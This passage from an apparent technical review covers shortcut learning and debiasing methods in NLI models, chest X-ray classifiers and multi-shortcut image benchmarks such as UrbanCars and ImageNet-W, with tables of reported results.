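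A possible reason is that a model has to detect overlapping pairs to make more cautious predictions on them. The finding also fits the experiments on Waterbirds, where networks with very different worst-group accuracy had learned similar features and differed mainly in their last layer. Mendelson and Belinkov point out that a more detectable shortcut is not necessarily harmful. But the finding does mean that good HANS scores are not evidence that debiasing has removed the shortcut from the model's features, and further fine-tuning on biased data might well bring the old behaviour back.

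### Larger models and rare exceptions

Larger models with more pretraining improved on HANS without any debiasing. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained on about ten times as much text. They also tested the models on PAWS, a similar test for recognising paraphrases. One PAWS pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. For this test, they fine-tuned the models on ordinary question pairs from Quora, where two questions made up of the same words usually are paraphrases.

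| Model | MultiNLI (%) | HANS (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

RoBERTa-base scored 11.6 points higher than BERT-base on HANS, about twice the gain Clark and colleagues got from the product of experts, and it was also more accurate on MultiNLI. Pretraining helped little or not at all on PAWS.

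Tu and colleagues argue that the models generalised from the few training pairs that contradict the shortcut, rather than because pretraining had taught them enough about language to handle sentences unlike any in MultiNLI. They counted 727 such training pairs in MultiNLI (McCoy and colleagues, who seem to have used a stricter criterion, counted 261). To test their explanation, they removed the non-entailed training pairs with the most overlap. Once they had removed 6.4%, apparently of the whole training set, most pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others.

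This is good evidence that the exceptions matter, although 6.4% of the training set would be about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727. Pairs with high but incomplete overlap probably also made the models rely less on the shortcut.

The exceptions took longer to learn than other examples. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when MultiNLI accuracy levelled off would have lost most of this gain. On Waterbirds, by contrast, long training made reweighted networks memorise the exceptions and do worse on new ones. Tu and colleagues leave open why pretrained language models do not overfit their exceptions in the same way.

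Models need more exceptions to learn harder patterns. Models trained directly on HANS examples quickly reached 100% accuracy, while those trained on 11,990 PAWS examples had difficulty reaching 90%. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, and the Quora data contain only 247 pairs of this kind, which may explain why pretraining did not help on PAWS.

Training on several related datasets at once can help a model learn from scarce exceptions to a spurious correlation. It raised BERT-base from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS and from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS, but it did not improve RoBERTa on HANS. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 exceptions from the Quora data, BERT's PAWS score fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, whereas removing 228 random pairs reduced it only to 44.3%. The extra datasets therefore helped mainly by making the exceptions in the Quora data easier to learn from.

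### Counterfactually augmented data

People can write more exceptions when a dataset has few. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) created what they call counterfactually augmented data by asking crowd workers to edit existing examples so that a different label applied, while keeping the text coherent and changing no more than necessary. For instance, one worker edited a film review by changing "worst" to "wildest" in the description of a scene from a sports movie, and the rating from three stars to eight.

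The edits are meant to change only the core features. If a worker makes a negative horror review positive, the word "horror" appears once with each label and no longer predicts either. For SNLI, workers edited the hypothesis in some pairs and the premise in others. When they wrote new premises for the same hypothesis, that hypothesis ended up with all three labels, so a classifier that saw only the hypothesis could do no better than guess.

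The table shows results for film reviews, using a small recurrent network without pretraining.

| Training data | Original reviews (%) | Edited reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| Edited reviews | 62.5 | 89.1 |
| Both | 81.7 | 92.0 |

Models trained on both the original and the edited data did well on both test sets. On SNLI, BERT's accuracy was more than 30 points lower on pairs with an edited premise than on original pairs, and training on the combined data greatly reduced this drop. A hypothesis-only classifier had reached 69% on the original pairs, but one trained on the combined data did hardly better than chance.

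These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, for two reasons. The combined training set of reviews has twice as many examples as either half, which alone could explain the small gain on original reviews. The edited test and training examples also come from the same editing process. A network trained only on edited reviews did poorly on original ones, which suggests that the edits have patterns of their own.

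Huang, Liu and Bowman addressed both problems in 2020 by comparing models trained on the augmented SNLI data with models trained on a similar number of unedited pairs, and testing them on other inference data. The augmented data did not help the models generalise better, and it made them less robust on some challenge examples. The edits are also expensive. Kaushik and colleagues' workers took four to five minutes on each one, and the whole collection cost about $10,800.

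One explanation, from Joshi and He (2022), is that a minimal edit changes one core feature and leaves the others as they were, so training on the edits can teach a model to ignore core features that workers rarely change. Suppose every original review contains a star rating and a description of the acting, and both match the label. If workers change only the rating, the description matches the label in all the original reviews and none of the edited ones. In the combined data, the description matches the label half the time, just like the word "horror". Descriptions therefore don't help a model predict the labels in these data, and a model trained on the data will do badly on reviews without a rating.

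Joshi and He also found that edits can strengthen an existing artefact. For example, if workers often insert "not" to create a contradiction, the edited data will contain even more contradictions with negations than the original data. They argue that the edits need to be more varied. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) provide some support for this in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. They used a language model to make larger and more natural changes to reviews, and training on the results improved sentiment classifiers both on the original kind of data and on new domains. In some settings, these changes worked better than manual edits.

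### Finding shortcuts automatically

Most of these remedies require a person to identify the shortcut first. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this step with language models:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for whether the hypothesis contains "never".
2. The program runs each test on labelled data and keeps the patterns that predict a label, then checks them again on separate data.
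3. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier must have been using the pattern.
4. The remaining patterns define the groups for last-layer retraining.

On MultiNLI, the method found the overlap and negation shortcuts without being told about them. BERT used nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa used six, so the same artefact can affect one model and not another. Retraining improved accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. On sentiment data, the method found patterns that predicted the label, but the classifiers used none of them. Debiasing against those patterns did not help, so a correlation in the data is not enough to justify debiasing.

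BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, so even this recent study does not show how much the large language models of 2026 depend on word overlap or clues in the hypothesis. The results of Tu and colleagues suggest that larger models should need fewer exceptions to unlearn such shortcuts. But HANS has been public since 2019, and a model trained on its templates could score well on it while still relying on the shortcut elsewhere.

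## Chest X-rays: hospital and demographic shortcuts

Neural networks can identify from a chest X-ray which hospital took it and the patient's age, sex and race, and disease classifiers can use this information as a shortcut. Debiasing can equalise error rates between patient groups at the hospital that supplied the training data, but the rates often differ again at other hospitals. Models whose features reveal less about a patient's demographics tend to stay fairer at those other hospitals. The evidence for data augmentation is mixed. Researchers also disagree about whether age and sex are spurious features at all.

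### Identifying the hospital from the image

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University's network. The metal tokens mentioned earlier come from this study. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

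| Training data | New X-rays from the training hospitals | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The model's AUC of 0.931 on the mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai images is misleading, because its AUC was only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. As a result, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mixture came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC equal to the average of these two shares, or about 0.86, which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

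The network could infer the hospital from the image without being given its name. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal tokens helped, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital's identity. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

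Training on data from a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, which used a different manufacturer's scanners. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a model could use the scanner as a shortcut for predicting it.

To test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each large hospital. Pneumonia made up 5% of every dataset, but its distribution between the hospitals varied:

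| Pneumonia at the NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The more the prevalences differed, the more testing at the training hospitals overstated the model's performance elsewhere. It is less certain that the imbalance made models worse in Indiana, because the Indiana data contain only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap. Despite the imbalance, the original model trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, so pooling data from several hospitals can still be worthwhile.

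### COVID-19 data in which the source gives away the label

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Several research groups had built COVID-19 classifiers by taking positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this setup with 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources then predicts the label perfectly.

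The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the other dataset, even though their positive and negative training images came from the same region.

The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem, so network size was not the cause. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled as infected may have had normal lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays a radiologist had judged to show signs of COVID-19.

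To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. These often pointed to the markers that show which side of the body is which, and to the edges of the image. The researchers then trained a CycleGAN to turn negative images into positive ones and back. It changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it also altered the markers and the image borders. Finally, they edited individual X-rays by hand:

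| Edit | Change in the log-odds of COVID-19 | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Give a positive image the marker from a negative one | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 |
| Give a negative image the marker from a positive one | +13.85 | Multiplied by about a million |
| Move the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 |

For each edit, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and no more than four of those swaps had a larger effect. The edits are stronger evidence than the saliency maps because they change the suspected shortcut directly, but these results come from only a few images.

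Reweighting cannot fix a dataset like this, because it contains no exceptions to upweight. Developers need positive and negative X-rays that hospitals collected and processed the same way. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset compiled by computer scientists. It found no such differences in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

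Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut that works in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in X-rays from new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model can use it and still pass the external test.

### Classifying X-rays without the lungs

With masking tests, developers can check for shortcuts without having to guess what they are. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 93,203 Spanish X-rays to detect five conditions. They trained one set on full images, two on images with the lungs blacked out, and two on images showing only the lungs. In each pair, one mask followed the outline of the lungs and the other was a rectangle around them, which also hid or kept nearby structures such as the heart.

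Networks trained and tested on chest X-rays with the lungs removed still detected disease well. Even with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed, the AUC was at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks must have used other clues as well. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs recognised only two of the 35 cases of disease, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

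Networks trained on full images also did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. This comparison is harder to interpret, because neither kind of masked image resembles the training data and masking everything outside the precise lung outline removes useful context.

Training only on the lungs did not reliably solve the problem. On full X-rays from the NIH, networks trained on full images reached an AUC of 0.72 for effusion, compared with 0.53 for those trained on the lungs alone. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the lung-only networks did better, at 0.60 versus 0.56. The test put the lung-only networks at a disadvantage because their training included no full X-rays.

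A masking test can also miss a shortcut inside the relevant region. When Sourget and colleagues hid the optic disc, which doctors examine for glaucoma, accuracy fell to near chance, as it should. But enlarging the visible region around the disc in only the healthy or only the glaucoma images strongly affected the results. The network may therefore have relied on the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma on its own.

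### Measuring demographic shortcuts

Demographic features are harder to mask because they are spread across the image. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly disease classifiers encode these features and whether debiasing helps. They trained most of their networks on MIMIC-CXR, which has 357,167 X-rays from Boston, and tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The labels were effusion, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and "no finding". The researchers also studied 32,259 skin images and 6,800 eye images.

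To measure how much demographic information a trained disease classifier encodes, the researchers froze it and fitted a logistic regression to predict age group, sex or race from its last-layer features. A higher AUC means the features contain more of this information. The classifier may not use it to predict disease, so they also measured the classifier's errors in each group.

They focused on missed disease, which is usually the more harmful error in screening. For the three diseases, the fairness gap is the difference between two groups' false-negative rates, the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy. For "no finding", it is the difference in false-positive rates, because a false positive there means the model missed a disease.

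| ERM models | Groups compared | Fairness gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, largest gap | Ages 18–40 and 80–100 | about 30 |
| Cardiomegaly | Ages 18–40 and 80–100 | 20 |
| Retinopathy in eye images | Ages 18–40 and 60–80 | 43 |
| Retinopathy in eye images | Women and men | 3 |
| "No finding" in skin images | Age groups or sexes | less than 2 |

Chest X-ray models that encoded more demographic information also had larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. Mendelson and Belinkov found the opposite pattern in debiased language models. The results may differ because some methods in the X-ray study directly train a network to hide the demographic attribute.

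### Debiasing at the original hospital

Yang and colleagues compared ERM with five other training methods. Two of them, Group DRO and ReSample, change how much each group counts. ReSample does this by balancing the groups in the training data. Another averages the network's weights over training, which is meant to improve generalisation overall.

The remaining two, DANN and CDANN, try to remove demographic information from the features. DANN trains a second network, the adversary, to predict the attribute from the features. If $\Phi$ is the feature extractor, $h$ the disease classifier and $q$ the adversary, the objective is

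$$\min_{\Phi,h}\;\max_{q}\; L_{\text{disease}}(h,\Phi) - \lambda\, L_{\text{attribute}}(q,\Phi)$$

The adversary learns to reduce its own loss, while the feature extractor learns to increase that loss without making the disease predictions much worse. CDANN does the same separately for patients with and without the disease, so the features can still reflect a difference in disease prevalence between groups.

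The researchers trained 3,456 models on the Boston data, one for each combination of four labels, four demographic attributes, six methods, twelve hyperparameter settings and three random seeds. Debiasing worked well on new X-rays from the same source. ERM had a 20-point gap between age groups for cardiomegaly, and ReSample sometimes narrowed the gaps. Some models trained with Group DRO or DANN closed the cardiomegaly gap while keeping a similar overall AUC.

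For "no finding", models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, which AUC does not measure. The correlations ranged from −0.45 to −0.85. A predicted probability of 30% might then mean a 30% risk for one group and a different risk for another. Fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores on this task.

### Why fairness does not carry over to new hospitals

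Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC on the other datasets, but fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. For effusion and age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

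Yang and colleagues explain this by splitting the new gap into parts. If $G$ is the difference between the error rates of groups 1 and 2, and $\Delta_g$ is the rise in group $g$'s error rate at the new hospital, then

$$G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{original}} + \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

Debiasing at the original hospital reduces only the first term. In one example, a "no finding" model trained on Californian X-rays had almost equal error rates for women and men. On the Boston data, its false-positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a gap of 3.2 points.

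A correction can also depend on a correlation that exists only at the original hospital. Suppose that younger patients there have their X-rays taken standing up and older ones lying down. A network uses signs of youth to lower the score for cardiomegaly by 1 on the log-odds scale. Debiasing might cancel this by teaching the network to add 1 for every patient who is standing:

| | Change to younger patients' score | Change to older patients' score | Difference |
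|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New hospital, where everyone stands | −1 + 1 = 0 | +1 | 1 |

At the new hospital, the correction applies to everyone, so younger patients with the disease again get lower scores than older ones. A network that does not encode age needs no correction, so the difference between younger and older patients with the disease is zero at both hospitals. This mechanism would help explain which models transferred best, but the study did not test it.

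The researchers compared eight model-selection rules that used only data from the original source. They considered only models with a validation AUC close to that of the best ERM model, and tested the chosen models on 42 combinations of new dataset, label and attribute. Choosing the model whose features contained the least demographic information gave smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap at new hospitals.

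The p-values for these comparisons are extremely small, some below $10^{-90}$, but they seem to come from 1,000 random resamples of the same data. They therefore provide little evidence about how often the result would hold at other hospitals. The evidence on race is especially narrow because only the Boston and Californian datasets record patients' race.

### Are age and sex spurious features?

Unlike a hospital's metal token, age and sex can be medically informative. Suppose that cardiomegaly affects 5% of younger patients and 25% of older ones, and that an X-ray shows a sign that multiplies the odds of disease by four:

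| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the X-ray | 5% | 25% |
| Probability after the X-ray | 17% | 57% |

If the model flags patients whose predicted probability of disease is above 50%, it will flag only the older patient. Its probabilities are correct for both age groups, but it will miss a larger share of cases among younger patients. A fairness gap therefore does not prove that a model uses a spurious feature, and closing the gap can make the model's probabilities less accurate.

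The main argument against using age is that its relation to disease can change between hospitals. Older patients at an outpatient clinic may be healthy, while those on an inpatient ward are mostly ill. A model that has learned the relation from the ward will overestimate the risk of older patients at the clinic. Age can therefore be a real risk factor even though how much a model should rely on it varies between hospitals.

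Yang and colleagues treat demographic features as potential shortcuts, but accept that a model should not ignore those that directly cause disease risk, as sex does for breast cancer. They suggest matching a model's reliance on an attribute to its causal effect. Race is harder to judge because it may affect disease indirectly, for example through socioeconomic status, and this relationship can vary by place and time. They leave the decision to those who deploy the model.

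Differences in prevalence explain only some of the gaps. When the researchers balanced the test data so that disease was equally common in each combination of age and race, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained. Other causes might include differences in image quality, how the disease looks or how accurately doctors labelled it.

### Distorting X-rays to hide demographics

Augmentation doesn't require demographic labels, and it could make demographic features harder for a model to use. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Drop the shortcuts* on 194,359 X-rays from the Boston collection. They rotated images by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye distortion. These changes are much stronger than the small rotations, flips and crops that Yang and colleagues used for all their models, which still had large fairness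 gaps.

The table shows how well networks could identify demographics and how much disease classifiers' error rates differed between groups, averaged over ten findings.

| Attribute | AUC for identifying it, original images | AUC, distorted images | Difference in error rates, original training | Difference, training on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.94–0.95 | 0.71–0.83 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
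| Age | 0.80–0.97 | 0.58–0.84 | 0.208 | 0.179 |
| Sex | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.027 | 0.021 |

The differences in error rates fell by a relative 5% for race, 14% for age and 22% for sex. These improvements are uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. Some other differences grew, including the difference in AUC between age groups, which rose from 0.114 to 0.125. The average AUC for detecting disease fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

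The results don't clearly show that hiding demographics made the models fairer. Race became much harder to identify, but the difference in error rates between racial groups hardly changed. Sex remained almost perfectly identifiable, yet fairness between the sexes had the largest relative improvement. The lower AUCs for identifying demographics also come from tests on distorted images, and distortion makes any feature harder to recognise. A further experiment partly addresses this problem, as it found less demographic information in the features of disease classifiers trained on distorted images.

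Wang and colleagues found larger relative reductions for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, at 53% for age and 31% for sex. However, the test set had only 243 scans. The disease was also not significantly related to age or sex in the data, so it is unclear what shortcut the augmentation removed.

This augmentation is generic, unlike stain augmentation for tumour slides. Researchers do not know exactly which features reveal race in an X-ray, so they cannot randomise only those.

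### Adding diseases to X-rays with RoentMod

Image generators allow more precise changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds a disease to an existing X-ray and is designed to leave the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged. It adds noise to the image and then removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". The tool combines existing image generators, so the researchers did not need to train a new one.

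Another shortcut a model can learn is to treat one disease as evidence of another. For example, a classifier might learn that people with fluid around their lungs are generally sicker, and then raise its predicted probability of every disease when it sees that fluid.

Two radiologists checked 800 edited images and judged about 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight conditions tested, the requested disease appeared in 89–99% of images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because the tool added them less reliably.

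They then added one disease at a time to X-rays with no findings and checked whether predictions for the other diseases changed. All four existing models they tested seemed to use the shortcut. Even Ark+, a large model trained on many datasets and the least affected of the four, ranked images 20 to 58 percentile points higher for other diseases after the tool added a lung mass. Some of these changes may have been correct, because the tool often enlarged the heart when the prompt didn't call for it. Radiologists saw cardiomegaly in 35–50% of the images for most other prompts.

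To correct the shortcut, Cooke and colleagues trained a classifier on NIH X-rays and edited copies of them. They compared it with an existing classifier trained only on the real NIH images. The Californian and Spanish X-rays in the table come from hospitals that supplied no training images for either classifier.

| Condition | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edited copies | California, real only | California, with edited copies | Spain, real only | Spain, with edited copies |
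|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.734 | 0.798 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.702 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.822 | 0.851 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.525 | 0.549 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | – | – | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

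The AUC improved in all but one case, although most gains were smaller at the new hospitals. The NIH results are less reliable because the two classifiers used different splits of the data, so the existing classifier may have trained on some of the test images. That would understate the NIH gains, though other differences in training could have overstated them.

The new classifier relied much less on other diseases, but it overcorrected in some cases. Each edited image had only one added disease, so the classifier learned to lower its predictions for the others, much as BERT learned a new shortcut from added passive sentences. Generating images with several diseases might prevent this.

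More varied real data still had a larger effect. Ark+ reached an AUC of 0.877 for pneumonia on the Spanish X-rays, compared with 0.675 for the classifier trained with edited copies, even though Ark+ relied on other diseases to some extent. Cooke and colleagues suggest combining edited images with larger datasets, but they did not test this or whether editing can correct hospital or demographic shortcuts. To correct those shortcuts, a developer would need to change the apparent scanner or the patient's apparent age without altering the signs of disease.

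## UrbanCars and vision-language models: several shortcuts at once

A model trained on chest X-rays could use the hospital, the scanner and the patient's age as shortcuts, but most debiasing experiments target one shortcut at a time. On UrbanCars, an image dataset with two shortcuts, correcting for one can make a model less accurate on images where the other is misleading. Models trained on web images and captions avoid some of the shortcuts that ImageNet classifiers learn, but larger versions are not reliably better on UrbanCars. Fine-tuning can make these models less dependent on shortcuts, but it sometimes lowers their ordinary accuracy considerably.

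### Two shortcuts in one image

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset made by pasting a car and a second object onto a background photograph. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The backgrounds are also either urban, like alleys and crosswalks, or country, like forest roads and fields. So are the second objects, which include fire hydrants and stop signs for urban, and cows and horses for country.

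In the training set, the background matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the object. The two match independently, so images where neither does are very rare:

| Background | Second object | Share of training images | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the car | Matches the car | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| Does not match | Matches the car | 4.75% | 380 |
| Matches the car | Does not match | 4.75% | 380 |
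| Does not match | Does not match | 0.25% | 20 |

Each row contains one group of urban cars and one of country cars, which makes eight groups. All eight are equally common in the test set.

Worst-group accuracy usually comes from the last row, so it does not show which shortcut a model uses. Li and colleagues therefore report how far accuracy in each of the last three rows falls below average accuracy on data with the same proportions as the training set.

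### When one gap shrinks and the other grows

The table shows these changes in percentage points for a ResNet-50. Some methods used labels for only one of the two shortcuts, as a developer would if they knew about only one.

| Method | Shortcut labels on training images | Mismatched background | Mismatched object | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
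| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group subsampling | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Group subsampling | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| CutMix | None | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |

With background labels, Group DRO reduced the background gap by about 11 points but more than doubled the object gap. With object labels, the opposite happened. Group subsampling and last-layer retraining followed the same pattern.

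Labelling both shortcuts helped with both, but it leaves some methods very little data. Subsampling all eight groups to the size of the smallest leaves 10 images per group, or 80 of the original 8,000. The network trained this way had an average accuracy of only 71.1%. Each additional two-valued shortcut doubles the number of groups and makes the smallest ones smaller.

Generic augmentation can have the same effect. CutMix reduced the object gap but tripled the background gap. It labels each combined image with a mix of the two source images' labels, weighted by area, which may reward a network for recognising a patch of scenery.

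Li and colleagues count any increase over ERM, however small, as amplifying a shortcut. AugMix, for instance, widened the object gap by 0.9 points. Each gap depends on at most a few hundred test images, so differences this small could be due to chance.

### Why removing one shortcut exposes the other

A model does not have to start relying more on the second shortcut for its gap to grow. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model in which the core feature and each shortcut add or subtract a fixed amount of evidence. If $s_{\text{core}}$ is the strength of the core feature and $s_j$ the strength of shortcut $j$, the total evidence for the correct label is

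$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{j \text{ matches}} s_j - \sum_{j \text{ does not match}} s_j$$

The model is right when $M$ is positive. Suppose that, as in the example with 1,000 birds, shape is 90% reliable (worth 2.2 in log-odds) and the background is 95% reliable (worth 2.9). The second object is as reliable as the background. For cars whose shape points to the correct label, the totals are:

| Background | Second object | Evidence using both shortcuts | Evidence after removing the background shortcut |
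|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Does not match | Matches | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Matches | Does not match | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Does not match | Does not match | −3.7 | −0.7 |

Before the change, a matching background cancelled out the effect of a mismatched object. The object's weight is 2.9 in both columns, but without the background, it outweighs the car's shape and the model makes a mistake. The table also shows why ERM did so much worse when both cues were wrong than when only one was.

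In Alavi's model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it lowers accuracy in other groups. In the example, removal raises the lowest total from −3.7 to −0.7. That total would become positive if the car's shape were 97% reliable (worth 3.5). A developer therefore doesn't have to remove every shortcut if the core feature outweighs the remaining ones combined.

Alavi tested this on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The work is a preprint, and Alavi used AI tools to develop the theory and run the experiments, so independent replication would be useful. But the UrbanCars results fit Alavi's well. Every debiasing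 method in the table above reduced the gap for images with two mismatches, even when it widened one of the other gaps.

Methods that infer groups from a network's mistakes have a further problem, because networks learn the two shortcuts at different times. After one epoch of ERM on UrbanCars, the network's predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice therefore corrected for different shortcuts depending on how long its first network trained:

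| First network trained for | Mismatched background | Mismatched object |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch | −8.1 | −13.3 |
| Two epochs | −23.3 | −5.3 |

### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues' remedy requires developers to know what the shortcuts are, but not to label them in each image:

1. They design one augmentation for each shortcut. For UrbanCars, one swaps backgrounds between the classes and another swaps the second objects.
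2. They train a separate final layer for each augmentation and one for unaltered images. All of these layers use the same features.
3. They train another layer to recognise which augmentation, if any, an image has undergone.
4. For a test image $x$, they combine the outputs $z_d(x)$ of the final layers, weighted by the probability of each type of change $d$:

$$z(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, z_d(x)$$

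The separate layers are meant to keep augmentations from interfering with one another. Style transfer, for example, makes texture less useful but can leave a watermark equally or more visible.

On UrbanCars, this reduced the background gap to 2.1 points, the object gap to 2.7 and the gap for two mismatches to 5.9. Average accuracy was 96.7%, about one point lower than with ERM.

However, the augmentations closely match how the researchers made the test images. As *MiMu* (2025) points out, the shortcuts in UrbanCars have a fixed position and size, which makes them unusually easy to replace. In Alavi's experiments, training with exact replacements of both the background and the object gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 20.0% for ERM and 80.5% for Group DRO, but training with edits from an image generator gave only 72.0%. Across Alavi's datasets, only 14–43% of the generated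 edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background type.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs in the "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. No carton photograph in the validation set has one, so ordinary testing would not reveal the shortcut.

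ImageNet-W is a test set that adds a watermark to every ImageNet validation image. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% with the watermark, and the average drop across the models tested was 10.7 points. On images of actual cartons, the watermark raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 40 points.

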